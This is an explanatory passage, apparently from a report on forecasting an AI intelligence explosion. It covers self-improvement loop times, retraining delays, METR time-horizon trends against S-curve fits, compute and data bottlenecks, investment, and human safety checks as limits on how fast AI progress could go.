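- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite.
- A_n grows without limit.

If the times taken by successive loops add up to infinity, the company can complete only finitely many loops before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of ability. If the total time is finite but ability approaches a ceiling, even infinitely many loops cannot take ability past that ceiling.

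Suppose the first loop takes a year and each later loop takes half as long as the one before. The loops last 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, so infinitely many of them finish within two years, and ability becomes infinite even if each loop adds only one point. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar process in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers and also design faster ones, each doubling of computer speed halves the time they need for the next.

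If no loop can take less than a month, the loops last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. In the table, every loop is assumed to double ability.

| Months since the start | Ability with no minimum loop time | Ability with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | infinite | 32 |
| 36 | – | 131,072 |

With the minimum loop time, growth settles into an exponential with one doubling a month. Larger gains from each loop would make growth faster, but ability would still be finite at every date, even if each loop squared it and the doubling time shrank towards zero. The shrinking doubling times in a forecast are therefore not enough to produce a singularity unless the loops also get shorter.

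### Infinite on one scale, finite on another

A score can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system stops failing, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100 percent.

Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An AI system with an infinite time horizon could reliably complete tasks of the kind METR uses, however long they were, but it might still lack creativity or need far more data than a person to learn something new. A longer time horizon also would not by itself shorten the generation time, because it measures the length of the tasks AI can handle rather than how fast AI works.

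Changing to a logarithmic scale can make super-exponential growth look exponential or slower. But it cannot remove a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite at a finite time, its logarithm does too.

### Which parts of the loop can shorten?

A company can apply some improvements almost immediately, such as better prompts, better tools, cheaper ways of running a model and perhaps fine-tuning (a short round of extra training). Ord estimates that one loop of improvement can take seconds for redesigning the code around a model, months for improving its main training, and decades for a new generation of chip-making machines. But the quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same.

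Training a new model takes much longer. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, estimates about three months for a leading model. A company can shorten this by training a less capable model than it otherwise could. If its training software becomes twice as efficient, it can train a more capable model in the same time, or one as capable as before in half the time.

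Davidson used this trade-off to estimate how much retraining would slow an explosion. On Davidson's median assumptions, once AI has fully automated research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. A sixth doubling would halve the training time, so the whole cycle would be twice as fast after six doublings. Progress would still accelerate, but each doubling of its pace would take about 20 percent longer. In a very aggressive scenario, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed from one to two.

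The delay is larger if AI automates research before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson also modelled this case, with software progress already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
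|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A 100-day training run makes the intelligence explosion take about three times as long, and a 30-day run about twice as long. An abrupt start would therefore partly slow the progress that follows, because the company would have had no time to shorten its training runs. With gradual automation, runs could already be short by the time AI takes over the research.

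The explosions in Davidson's model still reach infinity because the model sets no minimum time for putting an improvement into use. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. Cutting a 100-day training run to one day would use up a hundredfold gain in efficiency without making the AI any more capable. The company would also have to do much more of the training in parallel. Davidson warns that if it couldn't, retraining could cause a far longer delay.

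Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that training runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year and, on that trend, could last a full year by around 2029. Companies might still be able to shorten them. A more capable model was probably worth the wait while people did most of the research, but one that finished training sooner might be worth more if AI researchers could put each new model to use within days.

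Experiments and testing also take time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the time to the next, and that rising validation costs may limit growth. A company's existing AI systems can keep looking for better methods while the next model trains, but the company cannot use the new model's better research taste until that model is ready.

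### What training delays did to the forecasts

When Lifland and colleagues added training runs to the AI Futures Model in August 2026, the forecast takeoff became somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs became less likely. This is expected, because a few months of training would rule out many two-month takeoffs but hardly lengthen a five-year one.

Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suspected that the model still left out other steps that have to happen in sequence. Halstead therefore adjusted a personal forecast of the time from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all tasks. The adjustment sets a minimum of six months with 25 percent probability, regardless of the simulation's result. Such an allowance is reasonable because the AI Futures Project overlooked the need for retraining until recently, though the numbers are guesses.

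Halstead also shortened some of the slowest simulations, because AI might speed up the design and production of chips. Each simulation had an equal chance of a two-year, five-year or ten-year limit, or no limit at all. So the adjustments made both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely.

Lifland and colleagues expected rapid change despite training delays. Their November forecasts used Davidson's toy model, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software intelligence explosion happens. The delays are a better argument against a takeoff lasting weeks than against one lasting a year.

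### How much could change in a year?

Ord thinks an explosion might pass through several phases. Progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. It becomes super-exponential while automation shortens the generation time, then exponential again, but much faster, when the generation time reaches its minimum. Later it levels off as ability approaches some ceiling.

The speed of the fast exponential depends on the minimum generation time and the gain from each loop. The table shows the factor by which ability would multiply in a year.

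| Gain from each loop | Three-month loops | One-month loops |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 130 |
| 100% | 16 | 4,096 |

Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If each loop doubled it, three-month loops would be only somewhat faster, while one-month loops would produce more than three and a half years of such growth in a single year. Whether the minimum loop time is one month or three could therefore matter more in practice than whether the equation has a singularity.

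Davidson and Houlden estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that fully automating AI research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They gave about a 60 percent chance that progress would then accelerate further, at least for a while. They also estimated a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, three years of progress would multiply it by a thousand.

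Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. Leads would also matter more. A company three months ahead of a competitor has about 19 percent more of whatever is doubling if it doubles once a year, but eight times as much if it doubles once a month.

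Ord said in an interview recorded in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that one is still credible (summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026).

Measuring growth alone could not show whether a singularity was coming. Suppose ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, ability would rise about 310-fold in the first year but never become infinite. A few months of slower growth would not rule out a singularity either, because later loops could make up for them. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

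## Does the record so far look like an exponential or an S-curve?

The record so far looks like an exponential that has become steeper, not like an S-curve near its ceiling. In February 2026, a team fitted an S-curve to the best-known measure of AI progress and expected growth to level off soon, but newer models have gone far past the level that curve implied. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling would still fit, because S-curves look exponential until they get fairly close to the top. There is also much less data on work that is hard to score, including much of research taste.

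### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

A logistic curve that starts at 1, with initial growth rate r and ceiling K, follows the formula

x(t) = K ÷ [1 + (K − 1)·e^(−rt)]

The table compares two such curves with an exponential. All three start at 1 with a growth rate of 1.

| t | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 36 | 54 | 55 |
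| 6 | 80 | 388 | 403 |
| 8 | 97 | 2,297 | 2,981 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 6,878 | 22,026 |

At t = 2 the two S-curves differ by 6 percent, although one ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other. Measurements of AI ability are rarely accurate enough to detect a difference that small. By t = 6 the difference is obvious, but the curve with the lower ceiling has by then passed its inflection point, which is at half its ceiling.

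The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is r × (1 − x/K), where r is the starting growth rate, x is the current level and K is the ceiling. When x is a hundredth of the ceiling, growth is 1 percent slower than at the start. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10 percent slower, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would have lengthened to 4 months. If a logistic trend has slowed by less than a tenth, then, its ceiling is more than ten times the current level, but it could be ten thousand times.

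This formula also means that the percentage growth rate can only fall. If that rate rises, a single logistic curve can't describe the whole trend, though a new curve may have started partway through.

### The S-curve fitted in February 2026

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no built-in maximum, so it could in principle keep growing exponentially.

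Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They argued that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile because a curve that levels off fits the same data, but they did not claim to have shown that progress was ending.

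METR rejected logistic curves for this purpose because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, growth has shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the early part of a logistic curve lead to very different ceilings.

The two teams could reach opposite conclusions from nearly the same numbers because they measured errors differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself and squared the error in minutes. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 10 percent then adds 289 (17²) to the total error, while predicting 10 minutes for a 5-minute horizon adds only 25. Their curve therefore depends mostly on the few models released from late 2024 on, and even a large percentage error on GPT-2 adds almost nothing to the total.

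They also fitted a more detailed model, in which two S-curves multiply together:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from the model's size and training data. Reasoning ability comes from training models to reason before they answer, which OpenAI began in 2024. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to do so in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

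Ge and colleagues report a much smaller average squared error for their simple S-curve (27) than for METR's exponential (340). They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR's curve wasn't meant to minimise that error. The same problem affects one of their own models, a version of the detailed model with two exponentials. With the right settings it could have reproduced a single exponential almost exactly, but its error was 2,875 because they had fitted it to a different target.

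### What METR has measured since

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's horizons for the leading models just before and after June 2025 were 94 and 109 minutes, so the simple S-curve implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. METR had already measured a longer horizon in December 2025, 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models in the paper.

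METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, so the comparison with later models needs an adjustment. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new figures were within the old margins of error. Among recent leading models, GPT-5's estimate changed the most, from 2.3 to 3.6 hours. If the ceiling rose by the same proportion, it would be a little over five hours.

| Model | Date METR published its estimate | Time horizon |
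|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | 6.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 February | 6.5 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 April | 5.7 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 April | 5.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May | Probably at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 11.3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 November | About a working week |

Every model in the table is above the adjusted ceiling. The last row comes from a newer test. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found no break in the exponential trend, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

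The detailed model did little better. Its forecast for early July 2026 was close to METR's seven-month doubling trend. That trend gives about six hours, or about eight on the newer tasks, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2.9-hour time horizon in November 2025. METR had already published an estimate of at least 16 hours in May. The model forecast that growth would then level off, so later results can't make it right.

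But forecasts based on the seven-month exponential were also too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March, this already seemed much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ge and colleagues were right that the existing exponential was a fragile basis for forecasts, but their model implied that progress would slow down, and it sped up instead.

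The table also shows how easily a plateau can appear by chance. OpenAI's models alone had horizons of 6.6, 6.5 and 5.7 hours for releases between December 2025 and March 2026, but the company's next model in the table, released in June, reached 11.3 hours.

### How accurate are the time horizons?

METR's older tasks were too short for the newest models. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra notes that the test has few very long tasks and that many of their human completion times are guesses.

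The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting failed human attempts would lengthen them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical expert. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

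Equal multiples of the time horizon may not mean equal gains in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

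This could explain some of the rapid growth in 2024, when leading models crossed the easy stretch, but not the growth afterwards. On METR's figures, the horizon grew from 38 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 3.3 months. All of that growth was beyond the easy stretch.

A larger uncertainty is whether the trend extends to work that a computer can't check. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because every attempt at designing a test failed, that result can't show whether models are improving, so it isn't evidence for either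 shape of curve.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam's extrapolation for September 2026 is a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

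Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own 80 percent horizon for Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours in April. Doubling that every 3.6 months gives about 8 hours by September, which is still 40 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the rest may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam also discusses. If more than a fifth of short requests were impossible, even a perfect model could not complete 80 percent of them. The companies' data give good reason to doubt that a model with a horizon of a working week can replace a week of an employee's work. But four months of slower growth is too short a period to distinguish an S-curve from a slower exponential.

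### New S-curves on top of old ones

Technologies often keep improving because a new method takes over as the old one levels off. Suppose a new method arrives every two years, and each follows its own S-curve, eventually making AI ten times as capable. The table compares what happens if methods keep arriving and if the third is the last.

| Year | New methods keep arriving | No new methods after the third |
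|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 140 | 140 |
| 6 | 1,400 | 960 |
| 8 | 14,000 | 1,000 |

Anyone looking only at the total in year 4 would see the same exponential in both cases. The important question is whether a fourth method is on its way, and they couldn't tell that from the curve.

Ge and colleagues prove a related result for several logistic curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, slows each time one of the curves levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. With three curves that each have a growth rate of 1, the combined rate is about 3, then 2, then 1, then 0. Growth can't speed up in this version because every method contributes from the start. A speed-up requires a method that adds almost nothing until a certain date, as reasoning does in their fitted model.

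The drawback of stacked S-curves is that they can explain almost anything. Someone who forecasts that progress will level off without another breakthrough can always explain continued growth by pointing to a breakthrough. Forecasts of continued exponential growth have a similar weakness because, as Ge and colleagues point out, they assume that breakthroughs will keep coming. But the record of past breakthroughs gives that assumption some support.

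The idea becomes testable when a forecaster says which method will level off and when. The fitted model predicted that base ability would grow ever more slowly after November 2024. One rough test of base ability is how well an AI model does without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the written reasoning) puts Astra's horizon without it at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is imprecise because Astra could do nearly all of the test's tasks, and training a model to reason in writing may also improve its answers without written reasoning. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with base ability already levelling off.

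*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, made a similar prediction about reinforcement learning, which companies use to train models to reason. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of training compute. A company that uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share at most a hundredfold before it needs more chips. A doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

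Every exponential in nature ends, as people who expect a plateau often point out, but this doesn't help to predict when. Someone who knew only a trend's age might assume that the present is a random moment in its life, which would give the trend an even chance of lasting at least as long again. METR's trend goes back almost eight years, to GPT-2, so by this rule it would have about an 11 percent chance of ending within a year and a 20 percent chance of ending within two.

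The best reply to the rule of thumb is that people know more than the trend's age. Companies have kept the trend going by spending ever more on chips and researchers, and they can't multiply that spending indefinitely. Estimates of how long those inputs can keep growing are more useful than either the rule of thumb or the shape of the curve.

### How the scale sets the shape

The same progress can look like a plateau on one scale and an exponential on another. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which small gains in the accuracy of each step greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. If a model must get every step right and its errors are independent, its chance of finishing a task is its accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

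| Accuracy on each step | Steps the model can complete half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 277 |
| 99.875% | 554 |

Task length doubles with each row, but accuracy seems to have almost stopped improving because it can't exceed 100 percent. Any benchmark scored out of 100 percent must flatten this way as models approach a perfect score, regardless of how the underlying ability changes.

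If a chess program gains a steady 50 Elo points a year, as in the earlier example, its progress has three shapes at once. In the table, the program starts 400 points below the world champion.

| Year | Rating compared with the champion's | Odds (expected points won for each point lost) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 4 | −200 | 0.3 | 24% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | +200 | 3.2 | 76% |
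| 16 | +400 | 10 | 91% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially and the score follows an S-curve. More generally, if x follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, then x ÷ (K − x) keeps growing exponentially as x approaches K. So when the ceiling is known, "exponential" and "S-curve" can describe the same data.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) concludes that the question has no answer for AI ability in general. Telling whether growth is exponential or levelling off would require a scale on which each unit always means the same improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

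This objection is strong against claims about intelligence as a whole, but weaker when the scale measures something people care about directly, such as the compute needed to reach a given research result. Even then, the choice of quantity matters, since compute efficiency and final scores on TasteVal have grown at very different rates.

### An S-curve with a measured limit

TasteVal also includes a test whose ceiling researchers could measure separately. In this test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of experiments. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because repeating an experiment with different random numbers changes its score.

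To estimate this unavoidable error, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each. They measured errors relative to the typical earlier change in score between consecutive experiments in the same run. The unavoidable error was 0.211, while using the last score as the prediction gave an error of 0.608. They fitted a logistic curve between those two levels.

The best models are about halfway between the two levels. Models are estimated to close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030, with a 95 percent interval from October 2029 to December 2031. Going from 90 to 99 percent would take roughly another four years on the same curve.

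This forecast has a firmer basis than the S-curve fitted to time horizons, because Jaffe and Sherburn did not have to guess the limit from the bend in the curve. Their limit is still approximate, because they could not include the variation in how the Coder implements the same description. The true unavoidable error is therefore probably higher, and the models may already be closer to it.

Models' prediction error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Over the same period, their overall efficiency at experiments increased many times over, and its growth then sped up. One skill that contributes to research taste can therefore follow a slow S-curve while research taste as a whole improves much faster.

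## Could compute, experiments or people hold progress back?

Scarce inputs will probably limit how much AI can speed up research, but they are unlikely to prevent any speedup. Even with unlimited AI researchers, a company would need chips for experiments, data for training, money, and people's permission to continue. If any of these runs short, progress can stall while AI is still far below any limit on ability. Estimates of how soon this would happen differ enormously, mainly because nobody has good data on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

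### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the remaining part comes to take up most of the time. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a research project takes five days, and one of those days (20 percent) is an experiment that nobody can shorten.

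| Speed-up of the other four days | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 days | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.04 days | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 1 day | 5 |

The project never goes more than five times as fast, however good the AI becomes. This limits the speed of progress, not how capable AI can become. But progress would gradually slow once research effort stopped growing, because ideas become harder to find.

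The law also assumes that the amount of slow work stays the same. If a better researcher could get the same answers from experiments half as long, the maximum speed-up would rise from five to ten.

### Unlimited thinking on a fixed number of chips

The compute argument is similar but concerns the amount of each input instead of time. AI research needs both thinking and experiments. If they are poor substitutes for each other, a company with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed number of chips will soon have more ideas than it can test.

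The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input puts a ceiling on output. The AI Futures Model's throughput formula uses a substitution parameter, ρ, which is related to σ by σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The table shows how much research speeds up when only thinking increases, if thinking and compute start out equally important.

| σ | ρ | 100 times the thinking | A million times | Unlimited |
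|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

Epoch AI illustrated the argument with an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. If AI research were like manufacturing, it could become at most about six times as fast without more chips.

### Two answers from the same data

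Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself, using data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute chips for researchers should buy many more chips per researcher. The size of that response gives an estimate of σ.

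One paper estimated σ, which measures how easily thinking and compute can substitute for each other, in two ways. Using raw compute, it estimated σ at 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. It then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning how many training runs the size of the company's largest its research compute could support. That estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

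The results conflict because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so quickly that a frontier-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies bought far more computation per researcher, as if it could substitute for researchers. But they also kept paying for frontier-size experiments, as if researchers could not replace them.

Better software also matters less in the second version. It makes experiments more efficient, but it improves the frontier model in the same proportion, so the company can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before.

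The data can't show which version is right, partly because they include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also doubtful. Another estimate suggests that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute for experiments in 2024, which would mean experiments took nine times as much compute as final training runs.

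### Are factories a good guide to laboratories?

Tom Davidson had answered the manufacturing version of the argument a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Studies of σ often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an automated laboratory might change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And a laboratory can test ideas on small models, which has no clear equivalent in manufacturing.

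Davidson also doubted that algorithmic progress depends only on near-frontier experiments. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. The growing number of researchers may have made up for the decline in large experiments, but that would be evidence that researchers can partly substitute for such experiments.

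Davidson found it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, because they could design much better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software. Davidson therefore thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0, a range that includes the AI Futures Project's median of −0.155. In that range, a shortage of compute slows progress only a little at first but a lot later.

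Even so, Forethought gave only a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. One can reject the estimates from manufacturing and still expect compute to prevent the most extreme explosions.

### Can taste take the place of experiments?

Better research taste is the proposed way around the compute limit because it lets a company learn more from each experiment. Opus 5.5's results on TasteVal support this for small problems.

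The main objection, raised by one critic of the AI Futures Model, is that taste comes from running experiments. Suppose an AI system's taste doubles each time the number of experiments it has seen quadruples, and its company can run only a fixed number each year. Its taste would double between the end of year 1 and the end of year 4, but would not double again until the end of year 16.

An AI system might partly avoid this by studying the records of every experiment its company has run, which no researcher has time to do. But researchers never write down much of what they know.

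The recent trend is evidence against a strict version of the objection. The best compute multiplier on TasteVal rose eightfold in less than a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. So experimental taste has probably improved faster than the supply of experiments. But small experiments need little compute, and a large published literature covers them. A company does only a few of its largest training runs each year, so taste about what works at that scale may improve much more slowly.

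### Does progress come from algorithms or from compute?

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in AI ability in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated how many they took. If most progress came from larger training runs instead, a shortage of chips would slow AI even if research went well.

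Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes experiments. On this view, slower growth in training compute would slow progress less than many forecasters assume, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it a lot.

Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T like this:

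C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, ability is 100. Raising A alone to 100 leaves ability at 100, but raising both to 100 takes it to 10,000. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by dividing ability by compute. When both rise, they would find that algorithms had become ten times better, although that improvement would not have raised ability without more compute.

One estimate of algorithmic progress in the first stage of training is 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Because the estimated gains are larger at the frontier, past progress may exaggerate what a company could achieve if its supply of chips stopped growing.

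### Data and slow feedback

Companies have trained their models largely on human writing. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, argued that training on human writing was unlikely to take AI beyond human ability. The supply is also limited. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

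In mathematics and programming, however, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check which ones succeed. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the human writing it learned from did not limit its ability there. AI research has much of the same advantage, since an AI agent can change a training recipe and measure the result. In biology, an agent may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory work.

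Random variation between training runs can force AI researchers to run many experiments to confirm a small improvement. Suppose the results of identical runs differ by about 1 percent, and a researcher wants a measured gain to be at least twice its margin of random error (the standard error). Detecting a half-percent improvement then takes about 32 runs each of the old and new recipes, and a quarter-percent improvement takes 128 of each. If the large improvements run out, the number of experiments needed to find each remaining one could rise steeply. Better experimental design can reduce the noise but not eliminate it.

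Some feedback is slow no matter how many chips a company has. For example, it takes months to learn whether customers can rely on a model for projects that last months.

### Money and chips

A software intelligence explosion by definition needs no new chips, so a shortage of money would not rule one out. Money matters more before then, because companies have relied on rapidly growing compute for their progress so far. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute and software have contributed equally to progress and compute growth halved, software would have to improve 1.5 times as fast to maintain the pace of progress. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have contributed more than compute, a smaller increase would be enough.

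AI investment can't keep multiplying for long. If it started at 1 percent of the economy and tripled every year, it would reach 81 percent after four years and exceed the size of the economy in the fifth. Cunningham and colleagues call this running out of GDP. Investment could keep growing for longer if AI made the economy grow much faster.

AI companies pay for research largely with investors' money, so they are vulnerable if those investors lose confidence. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and delays to data centres. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year.

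Falling share prices do not affect the chips companies already have, and new data centres take years to build. Lower investment would therefore reduce the supply of compute mainly in later years. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, most of the effect would come too late to prevent that. If automation takes until the 2030s, a long funding shortage could delay it considerably.

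### Waiting for people

Some research tasks still need people. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. How much this matters depends on how quickly such tasks disappear. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better AI as both getting more research out of each chip and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Under Amdahl's law, cutting that share from 20 to 10 percent doubles the maximum speed-up, and cutting it to 1 percent raises the maximum to 100-fold. But the model leaves out limits on experiment compute, so a company that automated its last human task might still be short of chips.

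People may also choose to remain a bottleneck. Suppose a company spends two weeks checking each new model for safety. If training takes 13 weeks, the check makes the cycle only 15 percent longer. If AI cut training to one week, the same check would make the cycle three times as long, and the company would be under much more pressure to shorten the check.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories set limits on their models' capabilities and not cross them until the laboratories are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest moving chips from research on making AI more capable to other work. In their illustration, that research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute.

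Under Greenblatt's rule, in which research speed scales with compute to the power 0.45, this would slow research to about 58 percent of its earlier speed if labour stayed the same. Research would slow further if the company also had fewer chips for running AI researchers.

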